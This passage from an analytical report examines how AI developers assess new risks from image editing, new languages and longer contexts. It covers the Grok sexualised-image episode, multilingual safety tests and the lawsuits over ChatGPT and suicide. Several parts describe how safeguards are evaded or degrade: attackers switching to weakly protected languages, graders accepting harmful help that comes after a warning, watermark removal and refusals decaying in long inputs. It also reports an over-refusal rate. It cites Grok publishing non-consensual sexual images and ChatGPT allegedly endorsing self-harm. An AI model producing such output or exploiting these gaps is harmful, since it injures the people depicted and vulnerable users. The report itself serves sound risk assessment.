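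OpenAI added safeguards at several points. ChatGPT can refuse a request, classifiers can block the words or pictures a user submits, and another model checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI also banned edits to realistic pictures of children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier that enforces this ban recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children. One in five of the pictures it flagged was not a realistic picture of a child, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

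OpenAI tested the whole system on 364 examples involving erotic content, taken from human testers' work. The system avoided forbidden output 97.9% of the time but also refused about 12% of acceptable requests.

OpenAI loosened its rule on public figures at the same time. It had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting them at all, but it let GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that a laboratory's employees should not decide what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

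All this was part of OpenAI's ordinary safety work. The launch triggered no tests under the Preparedness Framework beyond those OpenAI had already done for GPT-4o.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Nine months later, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released image editing with much weaker protection. xAI owns the social network X, where its chatbot, Grok, replies to users from its own account. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to a news story carried by Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

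Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from Musk's post, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. They also reported a broader estimate of about three million by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation. AI Forensics had already published a smaller analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January.

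| Who counted | Images analysed | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. The CCDH used a broader definition that included underwear and swimwear.

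The two results are closer than they look. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, and 81% of 53% is about 43%, close to the New York Times' figure.

The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days it studied, this gives

101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. It is even less clear how many of the sexualised images showed real people who had not agreed to them, because none of the counts separates those images from the rest.

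By 3 January, Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. When Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January, Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

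Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke their laws, and France began one too.

### Which step of a threat model would have caught it

An assessor who only compared Grok's pictures with those from existing "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, might have concluded that Grok's image editing added almost no new risk. These apps had been spreading for years and are still easy to find. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 of them.

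The third step of a threat model, finding what now limits the harm, would have led to a different answer. Before Grok, an abuser had to find an app, upload the victim's photograph and find an audience for the result. On X, the photograph, the tool and the audience were in one place. This raised the number of attempts, because anyone could make an image by writing a short post. It also raised the harm from each success, because Grok published the image on a network where the victim's friends or colleagues might see it.

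Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, made the same point, saying that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 40 times that many sexualised images of women in nine days, though a video takes more work to make than a still picture.

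xAI's main failure was not using known safeguards. OpenAI had published a warning about altered photographs and a list of ways to block them in March 2025. X's own restrictions in January also show that it could have acted before release to reduce the number of images. Neither xAI nor X answered the New York Times' questions, so we don't know what xAI expected, but the problem would have been easy to foresee.

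What OpenAI warned about did happen, but on another company's product. We can't tell from these counts whether OpenAI's own safeguards were good enough, because Grok posted its images in public, where outsiders could collect them, while people use ChatGPT in private. People can get round the blocks that OpenAI and Google put on requests for nude images (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

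### Whether a catastrophic-risk framework would have looked

A framework limited to catastrophic harm would not have covered the Grok images, because millions of humiliating pictures do great harm but fall far short of its threshold. A framework like Cohere's, which includes child sexual exploitation, would have covered some of them.

OpenAI still handles deepfakes separately from the risks in its Preparedness Framework, which covers only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image generator released in April, lists more convincing sexual and political deepfakes as a new risk, which OpenAI addresses under its usage policies.

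But the framework did lead OpenAI to find a possible risk in image generation that it might otherwise have missed. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to possibly help, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models at the "High" level in biology. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had used a footnote to dismiss the effect of image input on weapons.

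The tests of everyday harm in the same report show why a company should measure what reaches the user. OpenAI gave Images 2.0 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, both in its standard mode and in a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Share of those that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
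| Forbidden pictures that the filters missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filters did worse in thinking mode, but the model made forbidden pictures less often in that mode, so forbidden pictures that got through were a slightly smaller share of all generated pictures. A company that looked only at how well its filters worked would have wrongly judged thinking mode to be the riskier of the two.

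OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, uses Images 2.0 as the baseline. On 193 prompts meant to produce sexual content, the main version of the new model let through one picture (0.52%) and the old model let through four (2.07%). OpenAI correctly says that this fourfold difference isn't statistically significant.

OpenAI again listed more convincing deepfakes as a new risk, this time relative to Images 2.0. Small gains in realism can therefore add up over several releases. The test measures how often forbidden pictures get through, but not how much more harm a realistic one does.

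OpenAI also adapted its written tests of biology and cybersecurity for Images 2.5. It had the model write its reasoning and answer inside a picture and then graded the answer. The model did not reach "High" in either area, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added both bans to the AI Act in July 2026.

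The ban applies to a provider if its system is intended to produce such material. It can also apply to a general chatbot if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or features, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the full test, which also requires safeguards that correct observed or reported misuse. A provider of a general system therefore has to consider before release whether the system could foreseeably produce such material and whether its safeguards are adequate, and keep responding to misuse afterwards.

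The test does not mention marginal risk, so a company can't defend itself by pointing out that users could make the same picture with an existing app. That rule is sensible for this kind of harm, because otherwise the maker of each new nudify app could use earlier ones as an excuse.

Many of the images counted in January might nevertheless fall outside the ban. The ban covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, but much of Grok's output showed women in bikinis and underwear. It is still uncertain how strictly authorities will read the wording. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027.

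Fines for breaking the EU ban on AI nudification apps can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban. On the day it took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta for information about the availability of nudify apps on their services.

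Enforcement is far from complete. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Downloadable models also make enforcement harder. Köver explains that whoever removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version, but the authorities still have to find that person.

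### Sora 2 and the use of people's likenesses

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, on 30 September 2025, together with a social app for sharing the videos. In its system card, OpenAI identified misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent as new risks. It first gave access to a limited number of invited users, and it blocked video uploads and uploads of photorealistic images of people.

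OpenAI's main safeguard was consent. Users could record themselves for a feature called "cameo" and choose who could put them in videos. OpenAI aimed to block videos of any other living people, including public figures. This was stricter than its rule for GPT-4o's pictures, under which public figures could be depicted unless they opted out.

The rule did not cover dead people. OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures, and users soon made crude ones of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of a recently deceased person could also ask it not to use the person's likeness. The block on depicting living people also failed in some cases. After the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in videos without his consent, OpenAI promised stronger protection in a joint statement with Cranston and the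 actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

OpenAI put a visible watermark on the videos to show they were AI-generated, but tools for removing it appeared within days. A watermark can warn ordinary viewers, but it does little to stop someone who intends to deceive them.

The two risks OpenAI named were real, so its general foresight was good. In the King case, it erred in deciding whom to protect. A threat model that listed the possible victims would have included the families of dead people. OpenAI could already block public figures, but it chose not to block historical ones. In the Cranston case, by contrast, OpenAI had a safeguard in place, but it didn't work reliably.

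OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, so no one can test on Sora itself whether the stricter rules would have been enough over several years.

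## New languages

Companies launch image editors and video generators as products, but a model often gains a language without any announcement, so a company that waits for a launch before assessing a language may never assess it. On a set of grade-school science questions translated into Hausa, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, GPT-4 answered 28.8% correctly. Most such questions offer four choices, so it did little better than guessing. GPT-4o answered 75.4% correctly, according to OpenAI. Between the two releases, the model had become useful to people who write only Hausa, including those who would use it to steal.

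### New victims and weaker safeguards

Clumsy grammar gives many scams away, so fraudsters who wanted to target Finland or Japan used to need somebody fluent in Finnish or Japanese. A model that writes the language well removes that need. It can also answer the victim's questions, which a copied message can't do.

Teaching another model Finnish adds little new risk, because free translation programs existed before chatbots and several models already write good Finnish. The added risk could be much larger for a language that no other tool handles well.

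A new language can also make the model's safeguards easier to avoid. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a handful of languages with plenty of training text, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). A model may be good enough at Telugu to help with a harmful request but still fail to identify it as one it should refuse.

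Ordinary users mostly stay in their own language, but a determined attacker can switch to whichever language the model refuses least often in. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in each of 40 languages and 80% in a 41st. The average refusal rate is still 98.5%, but an attacker using the 41st language succeeds with one request in five.

### Why a new language adds little to weapons risk

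Adding a new language usually increases the risk of fraud more than the risk of weapons. Somebody who wants help with a pathogen can translate the question into English and translate the answer back. The result may be clumsy, but the attacker is its only reader and can ask again. In a fraud, the victim reads the clumsy version and may stop replying.

This argument assumes that the safeguards work equally well in both languages. If they are weaker in the new one, even an attacker who is a native English speaker gains from the addition, because they can translate their requests into the new language and the answers back into English.

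It also assumes that the model can give the same help in English. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so a company that tests only in English may underestimate what its model can provide. The Forum doesn't measure the size of this effect. It adds that the same answer can be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

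The Forum also wants a separate baseline for each language, because people who search the web in a smaller language may find much less. In an invented example, English-speaking novices complete 20% of a planning task with a search engine and 30% with a model. Hausa speakers complete 5% with a search engine and 25% with the model. The model does worse in Hausa but gives twice the uplift, 20 percentage points instead of 10. Allowing the Hausa speakers to translate English web pages might raise their baseline to 15% and reduce the uplift to 10 points, so a test that forbids translation would exaggerate the danger.

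### What developers report by language

GPT-4o's outside testers spoke 45 languages between them, which made it more likely that somebody would notice a strange failure, but they didn't measure how often the model refused harmful requests in each language.

OpenAI also worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers to test the model's text in five African languages. The science questions gave these results:

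| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Hausa | 28.8% | 75.4% |
| Amharic | 27.4% | 71.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Yoruba | 31.7% | 65.8% |

A second set of questions tested whether the models repeated popular misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 59.2% of these correctly in Hausa and 81.4% in English. On new reading tests that the researchers wrote for three of the languages, it scored 59.4% in Hausa, 60.5% in Yoruba and 44.2% in Amharic.

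These tests measure quality, which matters to people who speak the languages, and they show an assessor roughly when a language stopped being a barrier. But they don't show whether GPT-4o would refuse to write a scam message in Hausa as reliably as in English. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to give the model the same harmful requests in both languages.

Developers still test knowledge in far more languages than they test refusals. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a general knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It tested harmful requests in none of those three and in only seven languages overall: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

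In Anthropic's combined results for the seven languages, the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of the harmful requests when developers used it without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model). The figure was 99.53% on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

A combined figure can hide a weak language. If Anthropic used the same number of prompts in each language, the unsafe rates without a system prompt could have been 4% in six languages and

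7 × 5.33% − 6 × 4% ≈ 13.3%

in the seventh. The website's result leaves much less room for this. Even if every unsafe answer there came from one language, the rate in that language would be only 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%. That is reassuring for the seven languages, but it says nothing about the other 35.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) contains even less detail. It gives a single figure for "Multilingual Safety", a change of 0.11 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro, and doesn't name the languages. The figure only compares the two models, so both could be much less safe in Swahili than in English without affecting it.

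OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models by kind of harm in its main tests of harmful requests. These tests use difficult conversations from real use, which are more realistic than translated prompts, but an assessor judging a new language needs results for that language.

Even test results reported by language may measure the wrong ability. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that classify content according to a written policy, so they can be used as filters. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 84.4% in French and 80.2% in Bengali on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges that these scores don't directly assess how well the model classifies content, and a model could answer history questions correctly in Bengali but still miss a threat written in Bengali.

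### The joint test in ten languages

In 2023, researchers found that leading models complied with harmful requests much more often in languages with little training text than in English. Models have since become far more fluent in many of those languages, and safety tests now cover more of them. Greater fluency helps a model recognize requests it should refuse, but it also makes any harmful answer more useful.

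In 2025, government institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, ran one of the largest public comparisons of AI models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. One of the models officially supported only English but could also use other languages, so a company that assessed only the supported languages would have missed most of what users could do with it.

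The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's safeguards. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Another model graded the answers, and people then graded them again. An answer counted as acceptable if it was safe and relevant. The institutes called the models Model A and Model B in the published results.

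On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Both models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English scores. The gap also appeared in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, which don't lack training text. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

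English is not necessarily the safest language for every kind of harm. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and about 14 below for Model B. Chance could explain some of these gaps, because there were only 148 privacy prompts and English was compared with whichever other language scored best.

The disagreements between the automated and human graders may be the most useful result for a company planning its own test. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. Most often, the model gave a warning and then harmful help, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

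Errors of that kind can reverse a comparison. Suppose 15% of a model's answers are really unsafe in English and 25% in Japanese. If the grader misses a fifth of the unsafe English answers and three fifths of the unsafe Japanese ones, the company will measure

English: 15% × 0.8 = 12%

Japanese: 25% × 0.4 = 10%

Japanese would look safer. The company therefore needs fluent people to check the grader in each language before it relies on the scores.

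The models produced more irrelevant or meaningless answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. In one case, a model answered a Telugu question about a private person's family by switching between Telugu and English and inventing a film career. Such an answer doesn't help anyone commit a crime, but only because the model's Telugu is poor, so this protection will disappear as its Telugu improves.

The exercise has other limits. Most results come from a single run, few people graded each language, and both models are now old. Translation changed the meaning of some tests. The Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the graders judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer described anything illegal in Canada.

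Writing prompts in each language from the start avoids some of these problems. In a separate exercise in Singapore, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for biased answers in regional languages and found over 1,000 stereotypes, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Tests covering weapons and advanced cyberattacks are harder to write this way because the writers must know both the language and the science. Most public tests in these areas are still in English.

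The Forum also cites research, as recent as May 2026, which found that safeguards are weaker outside English. The Forum considers it unclear whether the problem is in the models, the filters around them, or both. A company should test the two separately, because retraining the model won't fix a filter that doesn't work in Telugu.

### Phishing and fraud in Japan

Scammers use models to reach people in smaller languages. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write fake job offers in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The report shows how criminals use the model, but not how many more people they deceived than they would have without it.

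Japan is a good place to look for a wider effect because its language used to be a considerable obstacle to foreign criminals. The National Police Agency counts cases of online banking fraud, and the Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an industry group, counts reports of phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or card details).

| Year | Online banking fraud cases | Losses | Phishing reports |
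|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,734 | ¥1.1 billion | 225,000 |
| 2021 | 584 | ¥0.8 billion | 527,000 |
| 2022 | 1,136 | ¥1.5 billion | 969,000 |
| 2023 | 5,578 | ¥8.7 billion | 1,196,000 |
| 2024 | 4,369 | ¥8.7 billion | 1,718,000 |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Banking fraud cases in Japan rose almost fivefold in 2023, then fell by about a fifth in 2024, while models kept getting better at Japanese. The rise fits the idea that AI had broken down the language barrier. The fall may be because banks improved their defences, or language may not have been the main limit.

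Phishing reports fit the idea less well. They more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, before chatbots were widely available, and rose by only 77% in the next two years. Attackers evidently had other ways to write Japanese. For example, they could copy a real bank's message and change the link, or use a translation program. Reports also rise when more people learn where to send suspicious messages, even if the number of victims stays the same.

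Fraud has also grown where there was no language barrier to remove. Most Americans could always read a scam in English, yet losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The Japanese figures therefore contradict the idea that language kept phishing rare until chatbots arrived, but they can't show whether AI has made phishing worse.

Finland and Iceland could provide a better test, because criminals have fewer fluent speakers to recruit and less to gain from hiring them. A rise in either country would prove little by itself, so an analyst would need to compare it with the rise in English-speaking countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly fraud losses per person doubled from €8 to €16 in a small-language country and rose from €10 to €15 in an English-speaking one. The relative increase is

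(16 / 8) / (15 / 10) ≈ 1.33

Losses in the small-language country would be a third higher than if they had followed the trend in English-speaking countries. Before attributing the difference to AI, the analyst would still have to check whether the country introduced instant payments or changed how it counts fraud in the same years.

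## Longer contexts and long conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and published no system card for it. The model could take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or roughly 750,000 English words. According to The Decoder, that was eight times OpenAI's previous limit. Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A larger context window, like GPT-4.1's, is a different change from a longer conversation, and both differ from a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next.

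### What each change could allow

A larger context window mainly helps people who work with a lot of text. A thief who has copied a company's emails could give a model the whole collection and ask who can approve payments. An attacker could look for a flaw that depends on two distant files in the same program. Both could already do some of this by cutting the material into pieces and searching them. A fair test would therefore be to hide flaws in a large program, then compare how many the model finds when given the whole program with how many it finds when given pieces and a search tool.

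The main danger in a long conversation is that the model gradually behaves less safely. To test for this, a company can send the same worrying message as the 1st, 50th and 300th message in otherwise similar conversations and compare the answers.

Memory could make people more dependent on a chatbot. Someone may find it harder to stop using one that remembers their divorce and what cheers them up. The best test would randomly assign people to use the chatbot with or without memory for several weeks, and measure their dependence as OpenAI and MIT did in their trial of voice mode. Comparing people who switched memory off with people who left it on would be misleading, because the first group may have been warier from the start.

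### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in three sizes on 14 April 2025, at first only for software developers. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* advertised better use of long inputs and a score of 54.6% on a programming test, 21.4 points above GPT-4o.

OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 would not get its own system card because it was not a frontier model. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson later pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which covers releases with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and to a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI prioritized safety testing for models more powerful than any in the industry.

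OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then wrote on X that the model had matched GPT-4o on standard safety tests, was no more intelligent than o3, and brought no new modalities or ways of interacting with it.

At the same time, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* lists GPT-4.1's scores on two tests of factual knowledge (0.40 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on PersonQA), neither of which measures how well safeguards work after half a million words.

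Critics objected to the lack of a report more than to the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about testing fine-tuned models, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, expected very little marginal risk but disliked the precedent, since OpenAI hadn't published even a sentence saying it had run its safety tests.

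Mowshowitz also pointed out that a faster or cheaper model can make a harmful activity practical or profitable for the first time. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 mini cost 83% less than GPT-4o, so a criminal with a fixed budget could run it about six times as often (1/0.17).

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same instructions for a financial-advice chatbot, including 11 security rules. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI got better results from new instructions, which took four to five hours to write. The test did not vary input length, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1's larger context window had any effect. It does show that a business could lose protection by switching models, even if the new model adds no modality.

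### Whether context length should have counted as a change

Heidecke's remark about modalities was accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1*, a reference page for developers, lists text and image input and text output, with no audio or video. But context length should have counted alongside modality and ways of interacting, because it affects what people can do with a model and how much material its safeguards have to cover.

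Counting it would not have required a long investigation. Google's Gemini models had accepted a million tokens since 2024, so attackers gained little when OpenAI caught up. The remaining question was whether GPT-4.1 still refused harmful requests in very long inputs. OpenAI could have repeated 1,000 of its standard prompts with 900,000 tokens of harmless text in front of each. At the public price of $2 per million tokens, the input would have cost

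1,000 × 0.9 × $2 = $1,800

That is a small burden for evidence on the feature that most clearly set GPT-4.1 apart from GPT-4o. Showing that the two models perform equally on short prompts is a poor substitute for that evidence.

Under OpenAI's current framework, the same release would probably still go ahead without a new assessment, because GPT-4.1 was well short of the thresholds. A model such as GPT-6 Astra could need one, because its release depends on safeguards. If OpenAI had tested those safeguards only on short inputs, a much larger context window could make the model's Safeguards Report out of date.

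If GPT-4.1 counted as one of the most powerful models, European rules would require OpenAI to send the AI Office a full report before release. To reduce that work by calling GPT-4.1 "similarly safe" to GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to explain why eight times as much input could not foreseeably raise the risk. California would also require a public report if its law covered the model, but that report would not have to mention the context window.

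### Refusals and ability in very long inputs

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, ran a test much like the one OpenAI could have run, and included GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model. They gave four models 44 harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine. They used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions, so that failures would be more likely to come from length than from difficulty. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of other material, or up to 800,000 for GPT-4.1 nano. The results below are for random tokens placed after the task.

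| Model | Advertised context window | Refusals of harmful tasks as length grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

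Hadeliya and colleagues give Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in their summary, but describe it as half the original rate, or about 40%, in their results. Either would be a large drop, but it would have been of little use to a criminal because at that length the model could no longer do even harmless tasks.

The share of harmful tasks that a model completes depends on both figures:

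harmful tasks completed = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate on accepted tasks

A model that refuses 80% of harmful tasks and succeeds at 80% of the rest completes 16% of all the harmful tasks it is given. If its refusal rate halves on very long inputs and its ability holds up, it completes 48%, three times as many. If its ability falls to zero, it completes none. Poor performance on long inputs therefore protects people only until developers fix it, which they have a strong commercial reason to do. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a mild example of the danger, as it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks with up to 50,000 added tokens.

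A rise in refusals isn't necessarily good news either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of GPT-4.1 nano's extra refusals, and its refusal rate fell again at 800,000 tokens. They also found a small share of refusals came only after the model had started work, when it might already have gathered information or used a tool.

GPT-4.1 nano also performed better when the added text came from novels or Wikipedia than when it was random tokens, and worst when it described other tasks. The performance of both GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast fell more slowly when the added text came before the task, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the model's response. A company should therefore test with the kind of material its customers will use, in the order they are likely to use it.

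Attackers can exploit length, for example by spreading a harmful aim across a long document. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models this way. Length can also cause trouble without an attacker. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that its existing tests had missed failures in a model built for very long tasks, and that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

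### People in distress

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company did not say how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be.

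A long conversation is also more likely to go wrong simply because it contains more replies. If each reply has an independent chance *q* of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among *n* is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 1% over ten replies and 39% over 500, even though the safeguards are as strong at the end as at the start. If the chance per reply rises to 0.5% for the last 250 replies, the total is 78%. To tell how much of the increase comes from weaker safeguards, a company needs the failure rate at each stage of the conversation, not just the number of conversations with an unsafe reply. If the rate is constant, the company has to make every reply safer, whereas a rising rate points to a problem with length itself.

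On the day OpenAI published its statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Many other suits followed. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

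By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

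*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company fostered dependence. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

One of the newest private cases involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. The suit alleges that he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and similar tasks, and that its replies later turned to dark philosophy. It also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father believes the chatbot persuaded Mathias that someone of his character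 was bound to suffer.

These are allegations, and they may not show that length was the cause even if a court accepts them. Distress may itself lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer, and a model that flatters its users can do harm in a short exchange too. But the Habib complaint describes a marked shift between earlier and later conversations, which a test that uses only single messages could not detect.

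### Attackers and users

The evidence on misuse by attackers gives no strong reason to think that GPT-4.1's longer context window did harm. A competitor already offered a window as large, and the smallest GPT-4.1 model became much less capable well before its window was full. Strictly, the judgment that the added risk was small cannot be tested, because reports of misuse seldom reveal how much text an attacker gave the model. It was still reasonable for April 2025, but it would be a mistake to reuse it for a current model that can work through a large program for a day without losing track.

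By OpenAI's own account, a safeguard against harm to users that works when tested in short exchanges can fail in long ones. This does not show that GPT-4.1's context window is responsible, because the Raine case concerns GPT-4o and people were already having very long conversations with older models. A larger window could sometimes protect a user. When a conversation outgrows the window, the model may no longer have access to the earliest messages, including one in which the user mentioned suicide.

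Companies can also miss this harm because it can begin without a release. Users lengthened their conversations on their own, so a rule requiring an assessment when the developer adds a feature would not have triggered one. Developers therefore need to monitor how use changes between releases.

### What developers now test

OpenAI has since added tests for this kind of harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that with an updated GPT-5 in October 2025, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. OpenAI also said the model was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. That is a considerable improvement, but the model could still fail in nearly one in 20 of the conversations where failure matters most.

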